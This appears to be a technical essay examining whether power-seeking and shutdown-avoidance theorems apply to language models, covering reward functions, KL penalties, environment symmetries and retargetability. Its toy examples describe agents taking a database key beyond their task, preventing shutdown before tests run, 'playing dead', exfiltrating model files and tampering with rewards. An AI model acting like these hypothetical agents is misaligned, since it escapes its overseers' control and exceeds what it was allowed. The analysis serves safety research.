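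Song and colleagues show mathematically that empowerment sets a lower bound on an agent's average reward across goals when the discount rate is close to 1. They assume that rewards are spread uniformly over states, that the agent can reach every state and that it chooses better actions more often. But their proof sketch also assumes that the agent's long-run future doesn't depend on its current state or actions. This assumption fails whenever the agent can enter a permanent shutdown state, so the result doesn't cover the case that the shutdown theorem is about.

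## Which reward function a language model could be said to have

The coding agent in the previous section obtained the database key in 4/7 of the reshufflings because every arrangement of the seven rewards counted equally. To apply this count to an actual model, we have to say which reward function the model has, or at least which ones it could have had. The candidates are the pretraining loss, a reward function built to fit the model's behaviour, the grader from fine-tuning, and whatever goals the model ended up with.

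### Next-token loss

Pretraining has no reward, but it does have a number that developers try to make small. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the next-token loss of a model π is

L = −Σₜ ln π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose the text is "The sky is blue". If the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 after the first three words, that word adds 0.22 to the loss, compared with 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. We could try calling the negative of this loss the model's reward.

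But the loss scores predictions about a text that already exists, so the model's outputs don't affect what it sees next. Even if the model is nearly certain that "green" follows "The sky is", its next prediction still starts from the text's actual words, "The sky is blue". The loss has the same form as the one used in behaviour cloning, where the learner maximises the average log-probability of recorded actions in recorded states. Sun and van der Schaar describe behaviour cloning as the simplest kind of imitation learning. Developers use the same loss in supervised fine-tuning, with chosen examples in place of general text.

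We can still force this into an MDP by treating the model's whole list of probabilities as the action and the next stretch of the fixed text as the next state. But every action then leads to the same next state, so no action leaves more options open than another. The theorems use rewards that depend only on states. Under any such reward function, all policies earn the same total, so all are optimal. The loss does depend on the model's predictions, but those predictions are actions, so a reward that depends only on states can't represent it.

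The loss also has a different kind of optimum from a reward. Suppose that "blue" follows "The sky is" in 70% of the training texts and "grey" follows it in the other 30%. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If writing "blue" earned a reward of 1 and writing "grey" earned 0, the best policy would be to write "blue" every time. A model that writes "blue" 70% of the time is optimal in the token-level process only if both words lead to equally good results, so a model that has learned its training data perfectly isn't maximising any reward that ranks one continuation above the other.

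If a model's text is scored by its log-probability under the training data, a model that maximises this score will always produce the single most likely response. Recovering the 70–30 split requires adding a bonus for randomness (the entropy of the model's outputs), which the theorems don't include.

### A reward function for any behaviour

Instead of starting from training, we could start from what the model does and look for a reward function that makes it optimal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that there always is one. Take any policy, and define

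U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Following the policy gives a reward of 1 at every step, the maximum possible. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A. The construction needs a small change for average reward. A single departure from the policy has no effect on the long-run average, so the reward should stay at 0 permanently after the first departure.

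The construction relies on rewards that depend on histories, similar to the rewards for action logs that Turner and Ofer discussed. It usually fails if rewards can depend only on states. For example, the three-state machine can alternate between rooms x and y forever, but this earns the average of the two rooms' rewards, which is never more than it could earn by staying in the better room. So no reward for the machine's position makes alternating strictly best, though a reward based on a log could.

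At the token level, a language model always has such a log. If the model always gives the same response to a prompt, we can assign 1 to that response and 0 to all others. If it samples its tokens, it gives every token some probability, so the same method assigns 1 to every possible response and makes all policies optimal. Either way, any model is optimal for some reward function over its transcripts, even one that writes random characters, so we can't infer anything about shutdown from this fact.

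Shah was criticising coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with consistent preferences must act as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he reasons that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals.

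Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. By goal-directed she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Her claim that there is a force towards such behaviour is compatible with Shah's construction, because a twitching robot can be optimal for some utility function even if systems like it are under pressure to become more goal-directed. But this force doesn't determine which outcomes a system will favour, and we need to know that before we can say which reward functions to count.

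In a later exchange about Shah's argument, one commenter wrote that people still need a separate reason to think that outcomes are what matters to the agent. He thought training could provide one, because developers already train AI systems on outcomes, especially when a program can check the result. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but the question then becomes what the training reward can distinguish.

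### Reading a reward back from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Sun and van der Schaar contrast it with imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring a reward, and argue that inferred rewards are central to training language models. But more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour, even if we exclude rewards that depend on histories and assume that the behaviour is optimal.

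Suppose the toy model's 15 possible responses all have different rewards. If an optimal model always writes aab, we learn only that aab has the highest reward. The other 14 responses can come in any order, which leaves 14!, or about 87 billion, possible rankings. Watching the model write aab a thousand more times doesn't eliminate any of them. Within each ranking, we can also add a constant to all the rewards, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing which response is optimal.

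This ambiguity extends to whether the machine would avoid shutdown, which is the subject of the shutdown theorem. Suppose we watch the three-state machine go to room x and stay there. Rewards of 0, 2 and 1 for off, x and y explain this, and so do rewards of 1, 2 and 0. If somebody then locks room x, a machine with the first set of rewards goes to room y, while a machine with the second set switches itself off. We can't tell which set the machine has until we see what it does when x is unavailable.

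Such tests are easier with language models in one respect. Sun and van der Schaar explain that learning from a fixed dataset is hard because the learner can't explore behaviour outside the dataset. But at the token level, a language model's transition rule is known, so a researcher can start the model from any text and see how it continues. This is harder when the model has tools, because the researcher would also have to recreate the files, permissions and people.

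### What a grader can tell apart

When developers fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, they specify a reward. It usually comes from one of two sources, which have different reward domains.

With a preference reward, people compare pairs of responses and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is

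1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

where r is the reward model's score. Only differences between scores matter. Sun and van der Schaar describe the resulting signal as noisy, but it lets developers train for qualities such as helpfulness that are hard to define. The reward domain is whole transcripts. Two responses can have different scores if they differ by a single word, but two different states of the world must have the same score if the transcript is the same.

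A verifier's reward, by contrast, is defined only on pass and fail. For a coding agent, the verifier might run tests on the finished files. The reward then depends on the world outside the text, but only through whether the tests pass.

The theorems count every permutation of the rewards, but a verifier that reads only the final answer could not produce most of them. Suppose a maths problem has six possible responses, two ending in each of three answers. The verifier passes two responses and fails four. There are 15 ways to choose which two pass, and in 12 of them the two have different final answers. The verifier could not produce those 12, because it gives the same reward to responses with the same answer. It could produce only the other three. If there are 100 possible answers and ten responses for each, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ permutations. The verifier could produce only 100 of them,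 and only one of those marks the right answer as correct.

A reward model takes the whole response as input, so it is less restricted, but it is still finite. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters contains 112 billion bits, so it can represent at most 2 to the power of 112 billion reward functions. There are roughly 2 to the power of 10⁵¹⁰ ways to give half of all 100-token responses a high reward and the other half a low one. The network can represent almost none of these reward functions, however its developers train it.

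The theorems can still hold when the impossible rewards are left out. Turner devotes a chapter of his dissertation to cases in which only some reward functions are plausible. The swap argument pairs each reward function with its swapped partner, so it still works on a smaller set of reward functions if the set includes every function's partner. For the maths verifier, we can't swap the rewards of two individual responses, but we can swap the rewards of all responses ending in one answer with those of all responses ending in another. The result is a possible verifier, but it would mark a wrong answer as correct, which developers try hard to avoid.

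Pass/fail rewards also produce many ties. The coding agent described earlier has seven possible final states, of which submitting leads to one, editing to two and taking the database key to four. If exactly three of the seven states pass, there are 35 possible reward functions. In 20 of them, the agent can reach a pass by taking the key but not by submitting. In one, the reverse is true. In the remaining 14, or 40%, both can lead to a pass, so an optimal agent does not need the key. The count still favours taking the key over submitting, despite these ties.

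The verifier's score may also not depend on shutdown. If the verifier tests the files after the agent has stopped, the same files get the same score whether the run finished normally or somebody killed it at the end. No reward in this domain favours continuing to run once the files are finished.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers often add a penalty that discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the version they had before reinforcement learning. This changes what is optimal. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to response y, and β for the strength of the penalty. The trainer maximises

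Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the trainer's objective, it becomes

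β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is 0 only when π and π* are the same. The optimum is therefore π*, which gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Now suppose there are only two responses. The reference model writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The trainer gives a reward of 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. The optimal probabilities are as follows:

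| Penalty strength β | Probability of A when A earns the reward | Probability of B when B earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

With β at 1, rewarding B raises its probability from 0.1 to only 0.23, so the model still prefers A. B overtakes A only if its reward exceeds A's by more than β ln 9, or about 2.2β. The theorems' proofs rely on the favoured response swapping when the rewards are swapped, which doesn't happen here because the reference model stays the same. It would happen if we also swapped the reference probabilities, or if these were equal to begin with.

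With a weak penalty, the table looks much more like ordinary optimality, but long responses can still need very large rewards. Suppose two responses are each 200 tokens long, and every token in the first is half as likely under the reference model as the corresponding token in the second. The first response becomes more likely than the second only if its reward is higher by more than 139β. Even with β at 0.01, the reward difference must exceed 1.39, and a pass/fail verifier can produce a difference of at most 1.

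A verifier also doesn't influence how the optimal model passes. Every passing response gets the same factor, exp(1/β), so any two passing responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. Suppose the coding agent's tools behave predictably and 5% of the reference model's passing runs take the database key. Then 5% of the optimal model's passing runs take it too, however weak the penalty is. In this case, the tendency to take the key comes from pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, and the number of final states the key makes reachable doesn't affect it.

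Because r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, we can calculate the difference between any two rewards from the model's probabilities, but only if we know both the penalty β and the reference model π₀. A model that writes B with probability 0.23 has a reward gap of about 1 if β is 1 and about 2 if β is 2. If its reference model already wrote B with probability 0.23, the gap is 0. Since the formula gives some reward function for any set of positive probabilities, optimality under a penalty excludes no more than Shah's construction did.

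### Training rewards and learned goals

So far the reward has been a number that the trainer calculates. Whether the trained model wants anything like it is a separate matter, and Turner has come to think that his own early work blurred the two. He argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. His argument mainly concerned policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest form, these methods update the model's weights by

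learning rate × advantage × gradient of ln π(response | prompt)

The reward affects the update only through the advantage, which determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages a response the model has already produced. Turner compares the reward to a learning rate that varies from one example to the next. On this view, a reward strengthens whatever computation led to the response, and nothing in the formula gives the model a desire for reward.

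His example is a robot that a person rewards for putting rubbish in a bin. The computations that lead to the reward are the ones for recognising rubbish and picking it up, so training strengthens them. If the robot later realises that pressing a button causes the reward, it won't necessarily want to press the button.

Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find an optimal policy for its reward. Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in practice, because the agent would have to explore so thoroughly that it would soon destroy itself in the real world.

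He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for earning reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. This is a further kind of non-uniqueness, because even a complete record of the training rewards doesn't determine what the model will pursue when the three no longer coincide.

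A later version of the 2021 paper acknowledges in a footnote that it assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and that this is only sometimes true. In May 2023, Turner added a note to one of his posts on the theorems, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons were that reward functions aren't goals and that real policies aren't optimal.

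Some readers thought Turner was overstating the novelty of his argument. One suggested a narrower claim, that current reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function. This reader found the narrower claim more obviously true but less interesting. Another objected to Turner's claim that any reasoning based on reward optimisation was now suspect, since many people might have used the idea without making the mistake he described. A third agreed that the extreme optima of a reward function matter less than people had assumed, but pointed out that the reward still helps determine which motivations training selects for.

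Turner had argued that an agent early in training wouldn't be thinking about reward, so training couldn't strengthen such thoughts. By 2025 he accepted that this argument doesn't hold for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

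He also separates reward-seeking from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to do well, such as writing the expected test results directly into its code. Specification gaming is common, but it doesn't show that a model values the reward itself. As evidence on reward-seeking, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards modifying its own reward function, which Claude did in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is limited evidence for his position because, as he notes, a model can pursue reward without tampering with it, and researchers have no reliable way to test for that.

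We can still apply the theorems to a model's goals instead of its training reward. If a model competently pursues some goal, we can write that goal as a reward function and ask what is optimal. But we have to know which goals training tends to produce, and we can't learn that from a list of permutations. Suppose one coding agent's goal is for its code to work, and another's is for the verifier to record a pass. As long as the tests are accurate and every run reaches them, the two agents earn the same rewards. But if someone tries to kill the process after the code is finished and before the tests run, only the second agent has a reason to prevent it, because the first has already achieved its goal.

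## Finding the symmetries the proofs need

Even if we knew which goals to count, the proofs would still need a symmetry in the environment, and whoever applies the theorems has to find it. For Theorem 6.13, they must choose two sets of long-run options, D and D′, and find a swap that turns every member of D′ into a member of D. For the coding agent, D could be what it can reach after taking the database key, and D′ what it can reach after submitting its work.

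The theorem has a side condition that is easy to overlook, which is that no other option that could be strictly best uses a state from either set. Suppose an agent can save a report in folder x, save it in folder y, or run an unreliable script that saves it in y nine times out of ten and in folder w otherwise. Swapping x and y turns saving in x into saving in y, but it also turns the script into one that usually saves in x, which the agent doesn't have. If we assign the rewards 2, 1 and 0 to the three folders in every possible order, saving in x is optimal in three of the six arrangements and saving in y in only two, although the two options are copies of each other.

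When every option leads with certainty to its own permanent ending, this condition holds automatically. Finding the swap then only requires counting endings, because D contains a copy of D′ whenever D has at least as many endings as D′.

### Randomness that doesn't match

Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement hard to meet. Relabelling states changes which state has each probability, but not the probabilities themselves. If submitting leads to one ending with probability 1, and every option after taking the key has a 1% chance of crashing, no relabelling can turn the first distribution into one of the others, because those contain 0.99 and 0.01.

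The count can change too. Suppose the key lets the agent choose between two endings, submitting leads to a third, and a crash is a fourth permanent state. We can assign the rewards 1, 1, 0 and −1,000 to these states in 12 ways.

| Chance of a crash | Arrangements favouring the key | Arrangements favouring submitting | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1% after taking the key, none after submitting | 5 | 7 | 0 |
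| 1% after either | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The last row shows that the mismatch, rather than randomness itself, causes the problem. When both moves carry the same risk of the same crash, the swap is exact again.

If the agent has only these two moves, an approximate symmetry is still enough for some goals. Let η be the most that the mismatch can change an option's value, which here is 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest rewards. The swap argument works for any goal that favours submitting by more than 2η. With rewards between 0 and 1, this excludes only goals that favour submitting by 0.02 or less. If the list includes a reward of −1,000, the required margin is about 20, and no goal in the table favours submitting by that much.

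Corollary 6.14 doesn't avoid the problem, because it needs two endings that the agent can be sure of reaching. If Pac-Man's ghosts moved at random, a player who survived for a while couldn't guarantee any particular final screen.

### Three places to look

The token tree has many exact symmetries. The tree of eight three-letter strings has seven points at which the model chooses a letter, and we can exchange the two branches at each point independently, which gives 2⁷ = 128 symmetries. None of them depends on what the text means, because the rule that appends tokens works the same way for any text. Exchanging the branches that begin with "Yes" and "No" turns "No, the bridge is unsafe" into "Yes, the bridge is unsafe", and it turns a goal that rewards the true answer into one that rewards the contradictory answer.

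This symmetry can disappear once a program acts on the text. In a Unix terminal, "ls" lists files and "rm" deletes them, so swapping the two commands doesn't map the futures after one into the futures after the other.

A sandbox (an isolated test environment) is more promising. Turner and colleagues expect Theorem 6.13 to apply to many structured environments because a few separate factors can often describe them. Their example is a robot moving between three similar rooms. Its position consists of a room number and a place in the room, so changing the room number turns one set of long-run options into another.

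Files can work the same way. Suppose a sandbox contains 20 files, each of which can be deleted but not restored. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible final configurations. If the seventh file is deleted first, 524,288 of them remain reachable. If it is kept for now, all of them do. A program can list both sets and check whether the larger contains a copy of the smaller, provided the sandbox behaves the same way on every run.

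The result applies to delaying a file's deletion, not to protecting the file permanently. For an agent that maximises average reward, waiting is optimal under every goal, since it can always delete the file later. If all the rewards differ, deleting the file immediately is also optimal in half of the reshufflings of those rewards, because half of the configurations lack that file. The configurations with the file are exact copies of those without it, so the count gives no tendency to keep the file in the end.

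Outside a sandbox, nobody has the full list of endings or their probabilities. Suppose an agent emails 1,000 customers and ten complain. The usual 95% interval for the complaint rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A second type of email might have the same rate, but no amount of data could establish that the two rates are exactly equal, so a modeller can only conjecture the symmetry. Turner and colleagues similarly say that choices between two separate sets of long-run options seem reasonably common where actions are irreversible. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that one set contains an exact copy of the other in any given deployment.

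### The environment and the network

A symmetry of the environment says nothing about the network acting in it. Write φ for a relabelling of both states and actions. The two kinds of symmetry require different equalities:

- Environment: the probability of reaching φ(s′) after φ(a) in φ(s) equals the probability of reaching s′ after a in s.
- Network: the probability that the model chooses φ(a) in φ(s) equals the probability that it chooses a in s.

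The token tree meets the first condition when we exchange "Yes" and "No". A trained model that answers "Yes" 90% of the time doesn't meet the second condition. A useful model shouldn't meet it, because the two words mean different things.

The theorems replace the network with an optimal policy, so the network itself doesn't need to be symmetrical. They do require that swapping the goal swaps the behaviour. Exact optimisation guarantees this, but training that starts from a model with existing preferences may not. Retargetability, a weaker property, requires only that changing the goal can change the choice often enough.

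An environment can also contain options that a network would never find. Turner and colleagues describe one with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and the rest to a fifth. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trying actions would almost certainly never find the third or fourth ending. Its average achievable reward on the right is only 1/2, so going left gives it more control.

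They define a version of POWER for this situation, which uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal instead of the optimal one. A language model faces the same problem at a login page that accepts one random 20-character password. The token tree contains the right string, so an optimal policy can type it, but a network that has never seen the password has practically no chance of guessing it.

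### Goals that somebody could hold

An exact symmetry also pairs ordinary goals with very strange ones. Thorstad restates the theorems so that the permutations apply to a person's credences, the probabilities they assign to each reward function. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that an agent's reward function favors working code. One permutation turns this into 90% confidence that it favors an empty database. The theorem counts both sets of credences, though the developer holds only the first.

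If we keep only the permutations that produce goals somebody could hold, the "most" result no longer follows, because the proof may have used a permutation we removed.

The coding agent with seven endings, four of which require a database key, has 5,040 permutations of its rewards. If we decide that it is unrealistic to swap rewards between an ending that requires the key and one that doesn't, only 3! × 4! = 144 permutations remain. If the highest reward starts on an ending that requires the key, all 144 favour taking the key, and otherwise none do. The theorem's claim has to hold in every orbit, so it fails under this restriction.

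As with the maths verifier, a smaller set of goals works if it includes every goal's partner, but the guarantee may be weaker. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million symmetries would produce a stronger tendency than one. More symmetries do help in the two-room world, where they give the three-quarters guarantee in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Each symmetry swaps the shutdown state's reward with that of one of the three other states where the agent can stay. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore gets three partners that don't, and no two goals that favour shutdown share a partner. If only one of those swaps produces a realistic goal, the guarantee falls to a half.

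Weighting goals by simplicity causes a similar problem. Suppose a goal's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. If the swap is simple, a short program can produce the partner by applying the swap to the original goal, so the partner can't be much more complicated than the original. But if describing the swap takes 20 bits, the partner may have only about a millionth of the original's weight. We can then conclude only that goals favouring the larger set of options have some weight, not that they have most of it.

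### Measuring how far two processes differ

Since exact symmetry is so fragile, one alternative is to measure approximate similarity. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) do this in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, but they study a different question, whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also shut down in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown by a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

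Their first result concerns nearly optimal policies for a known reward function. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads, with similar probabilities, to states that are themselves close. Two processes are close if every state in each has a close state in the other. Suppose that in the original process, every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently close process, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches one in at most N + 1 steps on average, as long as no unsafe state is close to a safe one.

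That last condition rules out what they call "playing dead". They replace the route to the off state with one to a state that looks almost identical but lets the agent leave with a small probability δ at each step. If δ is 0.001, the agent waits 1,000 steps on average before leaving. With a discount rate of 0.9, their bound puts this state within about 0.01 of the real off state. Yet nearly optimal policies in the altered process never shut down permanently.

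The distance also partly solves the problem of duplicate states. If a million off states behave identically and have the same reward, the distance between them is 0 and we can merge them. But if a reshuffling gives them different rewards, they are no longer close. We can therefore use the distance to decide which states to merge only after we have chosen a reward function, whereas the power-seeking theorems count over many reward functions at once.

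The second result does not use a reward function, and it applies to language models. A state combines an embedding (the list of numbers a layer of the network computes from its input) with facts about the world that the model can't see. An action is a token, and the policy is the trained model. Inputs with similar meanings usually have nearby embeddings, so this description represents meaning in a way the token tree does not.

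In one of their examples, a user asks how to copy a file. The model might give the ordinary command, or it might write a command that sends model files to a remote server. The result limits how much the probability of eventually reaching a safe state can fall when the wording of the request changes slightly. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible, then for small enough changes

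fall in shutdown probability < size of change × (number of safe states) × (1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

An eigenvalue close to 1 means the agent can spend a long time in those states before settling. With λ = 0.99 and one safe state, the multiplier is 10,100, so a change of 0.00001 could lower the shutdown probability by up to 0.1.

The size of a change also grows quickly with the number of states. It equals the total change in the transition probabilities plus (n/2) × b × the total movement of the embeddings, where n is the number of states and b limits how sharply the model's output responds to its input. With 1,000 states and b = 1, moving every embedding by 2 × 10⁻¹¹ produces a change of 0.00001. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak to allow more than tiny changes. They also note that a more capable model may place test and deployment inputs further apart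 because it distinguishes them better.

To use this result, a developer has to specify the safe states, the starting situations, and how far the transition rules in deployment could differ from those in testing. The developer can estimate the original shutdown probability by running the model many times. But "eventually" shutting down is a weak standard, since an agent that resists for a week and then gives in meets it. Because the policy is fixed, we can't use this result to determine what most goals would favour. We can't use the other result for that either, so neither replaces the missing symmetry.

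### Comparing sets of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is closer to the original question but uses finite decision trees instead of MDPs. Some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each plan produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function depends only on the final outcome.

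Tarsney then imagines an agent with a randomly generated utility function. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, leave every range of utilities possible, and give zero probability to an agent that values everything equally. The agent breaks ties at random. Tarsney's results are about probabilities because he assumes that every reshuffling of utilities among outcomes is equally likely, whereas Turner and colleagues count goals without saying how likely each one is.

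He compares two options by the lotteries they make available, in four ways:

| Relation | What the more powerful option offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other offers, and more | more than half the time |
| Interiority | the same, with room to adjust every lottery in any direction | almost surely |
| Permuted inclusion | a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | at least half the time |
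| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy, with room to adjust in any direction | more than half the time |

A proof doesn't need a swap when one set of lotteries includes the other. If the agent can still submit its original work after taking the database key, it has every lottery it had before and some new ones. Tarsney treats survival similarly, since a surviving agent can usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Free information also keeps the earlier lotteries available, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

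Real choices rarely meet this standard, as Tarsney says. If taking the key leaves an entry in a security log, the agent can no longer submit its work with a clean log. Whether it has lost an outcome depends on whether we count the log entry as part of the outcome. The same problem arose with states.

Permuted interiority is the relation that best tolerates irregular randomness. The copy has room around it, so small changes in the probabilities don't spoil the result. But the relation is demanding, because the agent needs some control over every outcome in the model. Tarsney's appendix gives an example with four outcomes in which one option lets the agent choose between two of them for certain. This option has no interior by his own definition, since the agent can't shift any probability to the other two outcomes, though the proposition the example illustrates is still true.

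Permuted inclusion is easier to satisfy but proves less. Suppose one option is a lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other lets the agent choose between lotteries with probabilities of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second option contains a copy of the first with the first two outcomes swapped, plus another lottery. Yet the second option is better only if the agent prefers the second outcome to the first, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either option.

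Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict these choices for every distribution he allows. With ten outcomes, for example, one option might let the agent eliminate any outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, while another lets it raise any outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. If the agent instead assigns utility 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest, its expected utility is 1/9 under the first option and 1/4 under the second, so it prefers the second. Which option a random agent tends to choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is.

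The results become more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, because no other position offers any agent higher expected utility. Absolute power here means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney thinks the results may predict little in a world where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power has significant downsides.

To apply this framework to a language model agent, we still need a list of outcomes, the lotteries each option makes available, and a reason to think the agent's goals treat outcomes alike. Tarsney gives no argument that real systems' goals resemble randomly generated ones. A pass/fail verifier doesn't meet his conditions, because it rules out every utility other than 0 and 1.

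## Varying goals by prompt or training, without assuming optimality

Tarsney's random agents and the agents in the 2021 theorems always choose the best option. Language models often don't, so Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, fits them better. It replaces the optimal policy with any decision procedure that has an adjustable input, called a parameter. The parameter can be a reward function, but it can also be a prompt or a set of training examples, which people vary in practice.

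### Retargetability

Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ, and take two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ satisfies the following for every θ:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

So whenever a setting makes A more likely than B, rearranging the setting by φ makes B more likely than A. Every orbit then contains at least as many settings that favour B as favour A, by the swap argument from the 2021 theorems.

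A stronger version uses n permutations and has three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The rearranged settings are all ones that the procedure allows.
- Different permutations never lead to the same setting.

Every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. Leaving out ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in each orbit favour B.

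Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man that can die to a nearby ghost, end up with a cherry or end up with an apple. The utilities are 10, 5 and 0, in any of six arrangements. Here A is death and B is the two fruits, so there are two permutations, each of which swaps the utility of death with that of one fruit. The table counts the arrangements under which each procedure makes survival or death more likely:

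| How the agent chooses | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| probability proportional to exp(utility) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| probability proportional to exp(utility/20) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| at random among outcomes with utility of at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| at random among all three outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| always death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

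The two exponential rules have the same form as the formula that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, with temperatures of 1 and 20. Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival under each rule they tabulate, but their figures for the fifth rule give only a third. The theorem still holds for that rule because the other arrangements are ties and none favours death.

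The agent that chooses at random passes the test even though it ignores its utilities, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. So a tendency in this sense is not evidence that an agent has a goal.

The result also depends on what the parameter describes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If goals are about the first action, four times as many favour a fatal action as favour the ladder, but if they are about where the player ends up, most favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful to developers.

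### Three parameters for a language model

Turner and Tadepalli analysed planning and reinforcement learning, and suggested that their theorem might extend to other kinds of training. For a language model, the goal in the prompt, the fine-tuning data and the training reward look like plausible parameters. The earlier coding agent can serve as an example for all three. It has seven final states: one after submitting, two after editing and four after taking the database key.

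The goal in the prompt is the easiest to permute. The prompt ranks the seven final states, and permuting the names in that ranking gives 5,040 rankings. The set of outcomes stays the same if outcomes are final states of the files, but it changes with each prompt if outcomes are whole transcripts, because a transcript includes the prompt.

An agent that always aims for the top-ranked state takes the key under 2,880 rankings and submits under 720, a ratio of four to one. But a model might refuse to use the key and submit what it has. If it always refuses, moving a state that needs the key to the top of the ranking no longer changes the choice, and the condition fails. If it refuses 40% of the time, it is still more likely to take the key than to submit under those 2,880 rankings, so the ratio remains four to one. The ratio no longer holds if the model refuses 60% of the time, because it is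 then more likely to submit under those rankings too.

In the 40% case, the number of rankings that favour an action poorly predicts how often the agent takes it. Four times as many rankings favour taking the key as favour submitting, but if all rankings are equally common, the agent takes the key in 34% of runs and submits in 37%.

The effect of refusals also depends on what the agent does when it refuses. If it stops without submitting anything, refusals don't make submitting more likely. An agent that refuses 90% of the time then still takes the key more often than it submits under the same 2,880 rankings, and the condition fails only if the agent always refuses.

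Fine-tuning data are harder to permute. Suppose developers fine-tune the model on 1,000 demonstrations that all end in a plain submission. To switch the target to a state that needs the key, they have to rewrite every demonstration, because the new runs need steps that the old ones lacked. The permutation doesn't determine those steps, so the developers have to decide, for example, whether the demonstrator asks for permission before taking the key.

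The sandbox has the same seven final states whatever the data contain, but the model may not learn how to reach them all. The permutation also doesn't change the starting model, so if earlier training taught that model to avoid other people's credentials, 1,000 demonstrations of taking the key may change its behaviour less than 1,000 demonstrations of submitting.

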